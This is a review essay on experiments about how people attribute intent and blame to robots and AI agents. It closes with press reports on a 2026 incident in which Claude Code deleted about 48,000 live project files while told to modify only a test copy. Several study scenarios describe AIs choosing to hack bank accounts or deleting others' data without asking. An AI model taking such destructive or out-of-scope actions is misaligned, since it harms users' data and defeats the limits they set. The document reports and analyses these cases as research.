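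The overall averages for the person and the robot match, but students rated the good behaviours as more intentional in the person (5.40) than in the robot (5.00). The paper contradicts itself on the bad behaviours. Its results section states that students rated three of the four as less intentional when the robot did them, and its discussion states the opposite. The discussion must be right, because each student rated four good and four bad behaviours, and the overall averages match only if the bad ones averaged about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the robot. The students' explanations are also consistent with the discussion, since they thought a conscious goal was a more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake (2.3, against 1.4 for the person) or broke the glass (2.5 against 1.6), though all of these ratings are low.

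Zerka (2023) found something similar in a doctoral dissertation about ambiguous accidents. People were at least as biased towards seeing intent in a robot's behaviour as in a human's, and Zerka suggests that they picture the robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. People know that humans get distracted and drop things, but a machine is supposed to follow its program. If so, people who call a robot's action "intentional" may mean little more than "as programmed", which would imply less about motives than the word does for a human. This reasoning could still make accidents harder to excuse, because people may be slower to believe that an AI agent deleted the wrong folder by mistake than that a human administrator did.

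### A human, a company and a robot pollute the groundwater

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) gives the fullest comparison of machines with humans and companies. In its story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, but the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee in one version, a subcontracting company in another, and an artificially intelligent robot that can make its own decisions in a third. The story also states either that Jarvis knows about the pollution or that Jarvis does not. It ends with either a dry season, in which many people suffer serious health problems, or a rainy season, which dilutes the fertiliser so much that nobody does.

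These details combined to make twelve versions, and each of the 513 American participants read one. They rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis "knew" about the pollution and "wanted" it. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, where 0.01 is small and 0.14 is large by a common rule of thumb. The last column shows how much the effect of the illness depended on what kind of agent Jarvis was.

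| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Kind of agent | Whether people fell ill | Kind of agent and illness combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action was wrong | 0.189 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Jarvis deserves blame | 0.219 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Jarvis knew | 0.574 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Jarvis wanted it | 0.132 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Participants' judgments depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. For all three agents, participants judged polluting knowingly to be more wrong and more blameworthy than polluting unknowingly. They also credited all three with similar knowledge and desire. When the story said that Jarvis knew, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale for every agent, including the robot.

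The ratings of desire are more informative than the ratings of knowledge. The story states that "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew may only have been reading carefully. The story doesn't mention whether Jarvis wanted the pollution, so participants had to infer that. They rated desire higher when Jarvis knew about the pollution, but the average stayed below the midpoint in every version. So people distinguished between foreseeing a harm and wanting it, for the robot much as for the human.

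Stuart and Kneer's experiment doesn't test the side-effect effect, because they wrote no version in which the fertiliser helps the environment. In a preprint of the paper, they list a further item, "Jarvis intentionally polluted the groundwater", but they report no answers to it, and the published version leaves it out. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people call a robot's foreseen harm intentional, though it seems the best placed to do so.

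The two versions differ in other ways that affect how to read the results. The preprint records that the researchers expected participants to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. The published abstract mentions varying only the kind of agent and the outcome, although the methods sections of both versions also include knowledge, the factor with the largest effects. The main text of the published paper introduces Jarvis as a robot "which can make its own decisions", but the preprint and the published appendix say "who can take his own decisions". The appendix also lists "he" and "they" as the only pronouns in the questions, with "they" for the company. Participants therefore seem to have judged a robot with a man's name and pronoun, which would make it easier to judge like a man.

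### Whether people mean it literally

People say that a car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it has desires. We often predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, because that is easier than working out its mechanics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether participants carry this shorthand over into their moral judgments. If so, they might withdraw those judgments when someone draws their attention to the wording.

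To test whether people were speaking loosely when they said the robot "knew", Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again with four statements on one screen. One said that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and another said the same with "knew" in scare quotes. The other two replaced "knew" with "had information that" and "was aware that". If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the scare quotes or the more cautious "had information", but they didn't. The differences between the four statements were small, and no larger for the robot than for the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

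The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could agree that the robot had information and still say that it knew. Among those who judged the robot, ratings of "knew" with and without scare quotes correlated at 0.97. Part of that correlation comes from pooling people who read that the robot knew with people who read that it did not, but it also suggests that many participants treated the two statements as the same question. Asking them to choose the single best description would have been a stricter test.

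Other evidence is mixed. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Jaime Banks in which people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans who behaved the same way, but roughly 60% of participants said, when asked directly, that a particular robot had no mind. They also cite Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who found that people explain robots' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires but mention a robot's desires less often than a human's.

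### Less blame after a worse outcome

People usually blame a person more when the same careless act turns out badly. Stuart and Kneer found this for the human and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, a reversal Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. When harm occurred, participants also blamed the robot less than the human or the company.

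The evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for different agents is fairly strong (*p* < 0.001). The fall in blame for the robot itself is less certain. The *p*-value was 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not, so only the first result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Two results in the same direction are more persuasive than either alone, but only 181 people judged the robot across all four versions.

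The researchers favour the explanation that people withhold blame from the robot because they want to find a human who can answer for the damage. If nobody is ill, no one needs to answer for anything, so people have no reason to hold back from blaming the robot. In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer also consider the idea that people use blame to teach. People would scold the robot after a near miss so that it takes more care, but after real harm they would blame the human whose behaviour they most want to change.

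Judgments of the robot's knowledge may have shifted too. When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants rated the robot as knowing less than the human if people fell ill, but about as much if they did not. This would be striking, because the weather cannot change what the robot knew when it spread the fertiliser. But across the whole experiment, the effect of the outcome on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between agents. The preprint suggested that lower knowledge ratings cause the lower blame. The published version treats this as a hypothesis that needs more research.

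If the inverse outcome effect is real, it would make it harder for a company to shift blame onto its robot after a serious accident, which Stuart and Kneer welcome. It would also distort any training that relies on people's spoken disapproval, because a robot would receive less blame after its worst results and could learn to prefer riskier actions.

### More sophisticated robots and their owners

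The inverse outcome effect did not recur in Kneer and Stuart's other fertiliser experiment, in which the robot takes a 20% risk. The outcome had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot. The explanation about finding a responsible human could still hold, because these participants also answered questions about the owner, Shill & Co., and so could blame it directly. The original fall in blame could equally have been partly due to chance. This experiment also had no human in the robot's place, so it could not repeat the comparison between agents, which was the stronger part of the original finding.

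Kneer and Stuart varied how sophisticated the robot was. The simplest version has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It interacts with people only in limited ways and cannot reason about what they think. The middle version also has the concepts of pollution and human health, communicates in language, and forms and tests hypotheses about people's mental states (theory of mind). The most sophisticated version has all of this and something like emotions. It learns "distress", for instance, by associating the word with a low battery or an overheating motor.

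Participants blamed the simplest robot less than the other two and rated its knowledge of the risk lower, which Kneer and Stuart treat as a measure of recklessness. The middle and most sophisticated robots did not differ significantly on either question, so the quasi-emotions seem to have made no difference. Although participants blamed the simplest robot less, they called its action about as wrong as the others', which Kneer and Stuart find puzzling because people normally reserve "wrong" for the actions of agents.

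Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to treat an AI system as blameworthy once it has theory of mind. Their experiment can't establish this, because the middle robot gained several abilities at once. The concepts that the simplest robot lacked would be enough to explain the result. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, so participants had an obvious reason to deny that it knew. Testing a robot that understood pollution and health but could not reason about people's thoughts would separate the two explanations.

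Participants also judged the owner, Shill & Co., and were harsher when it used the simplest robot. They were more inclined to say that the company knew it was putting people at risk (effect size 0.036) and that it was wrong to have Jarvis manage the fields (0.071). They also blamed the company more, but this effect was smaller (0.017) and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart interpret these results as blame shifting from the owner to the robot as the robot becomes more capable.

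A simpler interpretation is that the owner of the simplest robot may deserve more blame for being more careless, without any blame shifting from the robot to the owner. Putting a machine with no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than putting a capable one in charge, and the study's questions were about that decision. To show a shift, researchers would need to hold the owner's carelessness constant while changing how far people hold the robot responsible.

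Dawtry and Callan (2024) found that a label alone can have a similar effect. People in their experiments attributed more agency and blame to machines involved in accidents when the descriptions called them "autonomous robots". The phrase "can make its own decisions" in the story about Jarvis may therefore have produced some of the resemblance between the robot and the human.

### Robots with a bad reputation

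People also infer a robot's intentions from what they have heard about it. Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, paired photographs of real humanoid robots with invented stories. In the stories, a robot might teach social skills to people with autism, assemble orders at a warehouse, or report children to the secret police. In the first experiment, 60 people rated the robots' faces before and after hearing the stories. They rated the faces as equally neutral beforehand. Afterwards, they rated faces paired with negative stories about 1.1 points more hostile on a seven-point scale than faces paired with neutral stories.

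In the second experiment, 30 people also rated each robot's behaviour on a scale from −50 (better described in mechanical terms) to 50 (better described in intentional terms). The average was −7, slightly mechanical. Negative stories raised the rating by almost 10 points compared with neutral ones, while positive stories made no significant difference. Maier and colleagues liken this to the asymmetry in judgments of human behaviour.

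The resemblance is loose. Informing on children is the robot's job in the story, so it is a goal or a means, not a side effect. The researchers also compared both kinds of story with neutral ones, whereas the side-effect effect is a difference between bad and good outcomes. They excluded five people who strongly doubted the stories, which is sensible for studying how beliefs affect perception but leaves out the sceptics among the public.

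The second experiment also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Negative stories strengthened a response associated with perceiving faces, about 130 to 180 milliseconds after a face appeared, but did not change the fast emotional response that similar stories usually change for human faces. Maier and colleagues infer that people quickly see bad intentions in the robot but are less moved by them. If so, people can attribute more intention to a badly behaved machine without much emotional reaction, which agrees with the evidence from patients with impaired emotional responses. However, the experiment had no human faces for comparison, and with 30 participants it could have missed a small effect.

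Swiderska and Kuester seem to have found the opposite. In the three experiments in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), people consistently attributed less of a mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. The two findings are compatible if people can think that a robot has little capacity for thought or feeling and still describe its bad behaviour as intended. Given both findings, researchers can't use how much mind people perceive in an AI agent as a measure of how intentional they think its actions are.

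### How the predictions for machines fare

Pettit and Knobe's theory allows for both of Kegel and Ghanem's robot results if people expect no particular attitude from a plain machine but hold an android to human standards. But the theory would then have to explain why a lifelike face changes the attitude a machine should have. Researchers could look for an explanation by asking people what attitude they expect of each robot, and whether the robot was "in favour of" or "opposed to" the side effect.

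If the wish to blame drives the effect, people who blame a machine less should also see less intention in it. The results for Jarvis partly fit this prediction. After harm, participants blamed the robot less than the human and, when the story said that it knew, credited it with less knowledge. But they did not credit it with significantly less desire, and the answers about intention, which would decide the matter, are missing.

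Adams and Steadman argue that people say "intentionally" to avoid seeming to excuse someone. Their account predicts a small asymmetry for anything people regard as a tool, and the results for the humanoid robot fit that prediction. The answers about knowledge fit less well, because participants who thought of Jarvis as a tool could have said only that it "had information", but showed no preference for doing so.

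The explanation based on ignored norms has barely been tested. It predicts that people will see more intention when engineers have told the machine to avoid the harm, but none of these experiments varied the machine's instructions. The nearest thing to a test is the simplest fertiliser robot, which lacks the concept of pollution and so cannot reveal its priorities by ignoring a rule against it. People blamed that robot less. The experiments also did not vary whether the robot would stay in use afterwards, which should matter if people judge intent to guard against future harm. The severity of the outcome had no overall effect on how much knowledge or desire participants saw in Jarvis. Oda similarly found that severity did not affect judgments of the lieutenant's intent.

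How people judge corporations only partly predicts how they judge machines. Participants blamed the company called Jarvis almost exactly as much as the human, but blamed the robot less than either once people had fallen ill. We would expect this if people picture the humans inside a corporation and blame them, but picture no one inside a robot.

All of these machines are robots, and most of them have a name, a picture or a face. An AI agent that deletes a database has no body. If androids produce the side-effect effect because they look human, people should show little of it towards software. But a software agent can explain what it did in fluent first-person sentences, and may apologise for it, which could make it seem more human than a robot in a potato field. Stuart and Kneer submitted their paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when few of their participants could have talked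 with software like that.

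## Experiments on how blame is divided between AI, user and developer

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge one agent at a time. But an AI agent usually has a user who gave it a task and a company that built it, so people can blame any or all of the three for the damage. Whom they blame affects who pays for it and who has a reason to prevent it next time.

### An AI that hacks a bank to make money

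Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story about a user called Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options, chooses hacking bank accounts as the best, and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also thought the AI did more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

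Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. The average answer was 16 without the AI and 38 without Brown. On a literal reading of the story, both figures should be close to zero, because Brown's request triggered the hack. Perhaps some participants assumed that an AI willing to rob a bank would eventually have done it for somebody else.

In this story, the AI hacks into the accounts as a means of getting money, and the money it gains is what the clients lose. Lau and Reisenzein found that people are much more likely to call a harm intentional when it is a means than when it is a side effect, so people would probably have blamed the AI less if the losses had been a side effect. Carro and Lagnado did not test this or ask whether the AI caused the losses intentionally. Their results concern goal-directed misbehaviour, which is harm that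 an AI agent causes because the harm serves its goal.

### Who decided on the hack

In the first story the AI both chose the crime and carried it out, so either could explain the blame it received. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown tells the AI to infiltrate accounts at the bank. In another, he asks only for money, as before. In the last, he makes no request but mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank.

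| What the AI decided | Blame for AI | Blame for user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user ordered the hack | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| How to make the money | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| Whether to make money, and how | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever decided to hack the bank. When the AI made that decision, participants blamed it about equally whether or not it had also chosen the goal. When Brown ordered the hack, participants also saw him as the main cause, although the AI acted last. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment by Cheung and others, in which both parties were human and people generally saw the one who carried out the order as the main cause. They suggest that participants saw an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse.

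Brown's score in the last row is odd because he received as much blame for telling a chatbot about his political ambitions, which breaks no norm, as for asking the AI to make money. Participants' answers varied widely, so they weren't just leaving the slider in the middle. Some may have read Brown's remarks as a hint.

The story in which Brown orders the hack also calls him "a malicious user", while the other versions call him "a user". The word "malicious" may account for some of the drop in his blame from 87 to 50. The rise in the AI's blame is harder to explain this way, though the harsher description of Brown could have made the AI look better by comparison in that story.

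### When the human does the hacking

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. In the new stories, the AI instructs Brown to make money, and Brown hacks the bank, either because the AI told him to or because he thought of it himself. 160 new participants read these stories, and the table combines their blame ratings with those from the original stories.

| Role in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
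| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was 40 points for carrying out an order and 20 for choosing the crime. This fits the idea that a human could have refused and an AI could not, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how much control they thought each party had, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

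The human and AI columns come from separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. The second group was about seven years older on average, which seems unlikely to produce gaps this large. A bigger worry is that the AI in the swapped stories wants money to launch its own political campaign. Participants who found this absurd may have ignored the AI and judged Brown as if he had robbed the bank alone.

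### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The next experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly. Participants blamed the developer most (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36).

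Surprisingly, the developer who ignored a known danger received about the same blame as the one who never looked for it, even though the first is close to recklessness and the second to negligence. Participants did see a difference between them, rating the first developer much better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62). A malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the first developer, making the gap in blame smaller than it would be if the stories were otherwise identical.

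Carro and Lagnado report that adding a careless developer to the story lowered the blame on the user, Brown, from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the blame on the AI. The developer may not account for the whole drop, because the story in which Brown scored 50 also described his political ambitions and the new one did not. The very first story also left them out, and he scored 45 there. A fall from 45 to 36 could easily be chance in groups of 50 and 78 people. On the other hand, the new story adds that Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have raised his blame.

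In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the user, Brown, had not asked for a crime, participants rated blame at 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and only 28 for Brown. Even compared with Brown's 45 in the first story, this drop is large enough to take seriously. It also counts against Carro and Lagnado's suggestion that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans, because here the added party was a machine and Brown still received less blame. A simpler explanation is that the user's request seems less important the more a story tells people about everyone else.

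Surprisingly, the tool received more blame than the model that directed it to hack the bank. The tool acted last, which people often treat as a reason for blame, but the story also says that it acted "autonomously" and doesn't use that word for the model's planning. Dawtry and Callan found that calling a machine autonomous was enough to raise the blame it received, so the word may explain part of the nine-point gap. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two components lowered its rating as a cause from 80 to 69, but 69 is the language model's rating alone, and the average for the two components is 74.

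### Mock jurors and a shared server

One scenario that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors is much closer to the accidents that AI agents cause. The owner of an electronics shop shares a server with a restaurant owner and manages it for both. He twice ignores advice from the server company to back up and label the data. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the other business. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of it belongs to the electronics shop, which loses $100,000. The AI deletes the data to free up space, but the damage to the shop is a side effect that it does not foresee.

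The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party was at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had developed and deployed it. The AI received some fault in 37% of verdicts on the deleted data, 40% on a leaked manuscript, 16% on a fake kidnapping and 10% on a harmful weight-loss plan, a scenario in which the company's product played no part in causing the harm.

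Jurors who blamed the AI had different ideas of what it was. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first. This juror did not blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers next told jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Three jurors had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One changed the division to 10, 55 and 35, which moves the AI's whole share to the company. Another changed it to roughly 12, 47 and 41, which increases each remaining share in proportion. The third gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45.

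Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or user. Compared with the first benchmark, it happened in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Only the victim gained blame in 23, only the user in 31, and both in 17. Compared with proportional growth, it happened in 26 of 95. The higher figure is based on the assumption that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. That may be good policy, but a juror who increases everyone's share in proportion has not turned against the victim. The lower figure is the better measure of how often jurors did turn against the victim, though it probably includes some who changed their minds when asked a second time.

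Courts usually reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. In the data-loss scenario, the shop owner's share averaged 41% after the researchers removed the AI from the list.

However, jurors did not often adjust their findings to help him. Some learned that a small change could decide who paid, for example under a rule that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault or more. Among these jurors, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard about it. This is modest evidence that jurors were reporting what they believed, since those who wanted a particular result could have altered their verdicts to get it.

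### What moves blame onto the AI

About a third of the jurors gave the AI any fault, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI that chose to hack the bank an average of 74 out of 100 for blame. The bank robbery was a crime with an obvious culprit, while the jurors had a careless victim to consider. The jurors also had to divide a fixed total, so any percentage they gave the AI reduced the share left for others. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone heavily.

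*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used both kinds of question to study mind perception, which is how far people credit something with thought, planning or feeling. In the first experiment, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, including one in which an AI prioritizes high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines. On average, they gave the AI 8% of the responsibility, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

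That correlation could arise because people who already blame an AI then look for a mind in it, so Joo varied the AI's description. Some participants read that the vaccine system was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. They rated its fault at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 among people who read about an unnamed program. This time participants rated each party on its own scale, and they did not blame the programmer and company less when the AI had a personality. Ratings for both were slightly higher, but not significantly.

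In the third experiment, Joo again had people divide 100% of the blame. An AI that showed violent videos to a small child received 10% when it was called "Tony" and liked playing the guitar, and 6% when it had no name. The company received 23% when the AI was Tony and 29% when it had no name. Joo sees this as a first sign that companies could use a human-like AI as a scapegoat, but warns that the result depends on how blame is measured. That warning deserves more weight than the scapegoat interpretation, because when shares must add up to 100%, any increase for the AI has to come from someone else's share, and the company's blame did not fall when people could answer freely. Both results in the third experiment are also just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would be significant on a standard two-tailed test.

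Tony was also described as having situational awareness and being able to make intentional decisions. Both are directly relevant to blame, so the extra four points may have little to do with the guitar. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how much mind they saw in AI systems (correlations of 0.12 for planning and 0.11 for feeling). But the researchers asked about the systems that people used in daily life, so the answers may not reflect how jurors pictured the AI in the story.

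When it is unclear who caused a failure, people may be less likely to suspect a machine that seems intelligent. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people play a money game with a woman, a small robot and a computer. The partners' choices came in random order, and a false average made participants think they had done badly. Participants who considered the robot more capable of planning saw it as less of a cause of their poor result, while those who considered it more capable of feeling held it more responsible. Neither relationship appeared for the computer. People might therefore give an AI agent that seems competent the benefit of the doubt before they check its logs.

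Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. They ran three experiments with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on the party that had broken a norm than on the one that had not, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third experiment, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

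The results of Carro and Lagnado's role swap are partly consistent with this. When one party asked only for money and the other chose to rob a bank, participants blamed the robber more, whether the robber was Brown or the AI. But they gave the human robber 20 points more blame than the AI robber. Breaking a norm can therefore determine who gets more of the blame, but the amount also depends on whether a human or an AI broke it.

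The seriousness of a wrong affects blame for the AI less than blame for its developer or user. In the first experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant. Some read that it did so because she was a woman. This raised blame for the developer (effect size 0.17) and for the firm using the system (0.08), but had no significant effect on blame for the AI (0.01). In a second experiment, with 406 people, a hospital's AI classified a patient as non-critical. Participants blamed the hospital considerably more if the patient died than if a doctor later saw her and prescribed medication (0.07), while the effect on blame for the AI was small (0.02).

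After a third experiment, Lima and colleagues concluded that how much people blame an AI depends mainly on whether they think a machine can be blamed at all. People who think it can be blame the AI as much as they blame the humans, and the rest hardly blame it. The conclusion rests largely on participants' explanations of their own answers, because an attempt to vary how autonomous the AI seemed did not work. If it is right, an AI's average blame score combines two groups and may not match any individual's view. A company trying to predict how the public would react to an accident would learn more from the size of each group.

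### Do people blame machines more than humans?

Studies disagree on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two studies of driving. Awad and others found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and others found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment by Malle and others in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for not sacrificing one person to save many. Lima and colleagues mention a contrary result by Lee and others, whose participants did not blame robots for what they did in this kind of dilemma. In the fertiliser studies, people blamed the robot less than a human after serious harm.

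Some of this conflict arises because researchers can compare a machine either with the human beside it in the same story or with a human who does the same thing in another story. The AI that chose to hack the bank received more blame than its user (74 against 50) but less than a human who made the same choice (94). People seem hard on machines if only the first comparison is quoted, and lenient if only the second is. This can't explain the dilemma experiment by Malle and others, though, because they compared a robot and a human in the same position.

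Autonomy doesn't seem to explain why people would blame an AI more than a human either, though it might narrow the gap when they blame the AI less. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, giving the AI greater freedom of choice brought its blame closer to the human's, but not up to it. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found that people held an AI slightly more responsible when it was described as completely autonomous instead of supervised (effect size 0.01). Whether the agent was a human or a machine had a much larger effect (0.35), with humans held more responsible.

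Joo's experiments show that the wording of the question clearly affects whether people who blame one party more blame another less. It seems to have less effect on who gets the most blame. In those experiments, the AI received less blame than any of the human parties, both when people divided 100% of the blame and when they rated each party freely. Lima, Cha and colleagues asked about responsibility and punishment separately, and humans received more of both than AI did.

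Differences in the task may best explain why the studies disagree, provided that the task includes what people expect of a machine doing it. If people think a robot should calculate and save the larger number, a robot that refuses breaks a norm that may not apply to a human. Meier and colleagues' results fit this idea, since people treated humans and machines alike when each had plainly broken or kept a norm. The general type of task isn't enough to explain the disagreement, because studies of driving also disagree with each other. A good test would be to ask people how a human and a machine should each behave, then check whether differences in those expectations predict differences in blame. People may not yet have firm expectations about an AI agent that manages a server. If so, their judgments will depend heavily on how a report describes what the agent was supposed to do.

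### Punishing the machine or the person who used it

Blaming an AI is easy and may mean little. Punishment seems a stricter test of whether people hold a machine responsible, but many people are willing to punish one even though they think it would be pointless. Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about harm done in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The wish to punish averaged 1.4 for the machines and 2.4 for the human on a scale from 0 to 3.

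The same people thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.5, against 1.9 for the human). They doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay compensation. They thought a machine could learn from its mistakes, but this belief was unrelated to how much they wanted to punish it. Their wish to punish may express disapproval of the harm, since it doesn't seem to be aimed at improving the machine. If so, it is poor evidence that they think the machine meant to cause the harm.

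*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money to test whether people can shift some of the blame for a decision by delegating it to a machine. The 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another person's payment. The substitute was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected person could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

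After a bad result, participants gave an average of €0.85 to people who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to another person made hardly any difference (€0.73 against €0.83). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines.

The evidence for this is weak. Even after a failure, the average participant added money, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. The researchers also did not test whether delegating to a machine brought a larger gain than delegating to a person. People who delegated to the algorithm received €0.44 more after a bad result, but they also received €0.32 more after a good one, so participants may simply have approved slightly of using the algorithm. People who could have used the algorithm to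 avoid blame did not clearly do so, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be due to chance.

Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* separates intentions from outcomes more directly, using a game in which chance can turn a fair intention into an unfair outcome, or the reverse. Participants can then punish a human or an AI decision-maker. In the preliminary results, punishment depends mainly on the outcome. Intentions make only a marginal difference for human decision-makers, and when the outcome was unintended, people punish humans and AI systems about equally. In the story about Jarvis and the fertiliser, by contrast, blame depended far more on what the agent knew than on whether anyone fell ill. The difference between blame and punishment could reconcile these results, since Kupfer and colleagues'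 review found that outcomes affect punishment in particular. Evidence that an AI agent did not mean to delete a database might therefore reduce how much people blame it but still leave them wanting somebody to be punished.

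## How the public and the press describe real accidents

After a real accident, people have to rely on the victim's account, whatever the AI agent wrote afterwards, and a headline to judge what the agent knew and wanted. Two accidents in autumn 2026 drew coverage in several countries. In both, Anthropic's AI model Claude was working as an agent on a user's files.

### A test copy full of links

In September, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something"; InternetUA, 2026) reports that the developer gave the agent eleven repair tasks and that the first ten went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project where it could test fixes without touching the working files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026)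 quotes the instruction: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary Windows folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied the folders there. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

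The script also damaged the local records of Git, the program that stores a project's past versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. When the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, and added, "I broke something." All of this comes from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

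Deleting the old mirror was a means of rebuilding it. Losing the live files did nothing for the task, so it was a side effect, and apparently an unforeseen one. The case resembles the invented one in which a test folder contains a hidden link to live files, but a script can check whether a folder is a junction before entering it. The copy contained 614 junctions, so there is a strong argument that a careful administrator would have checked, which would make this closer to negligence than to pure accident. If the agent had already found the links and went ahead without checking where they led, it would be closer to recklessness, but only the session log could settle whether that happened.

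This was a scoping failure even though the developer had stated the scope clearly, because nothing on the computer enforced it. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot's summary of the discussion, people were laughing at the agent's message but harshly criticised the developer for ignoring basic good practice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also describes commenters criticising the lack of remote backups. A subheading in Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reads "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees". FAFO is crude slang for bringing trouble on yourself.

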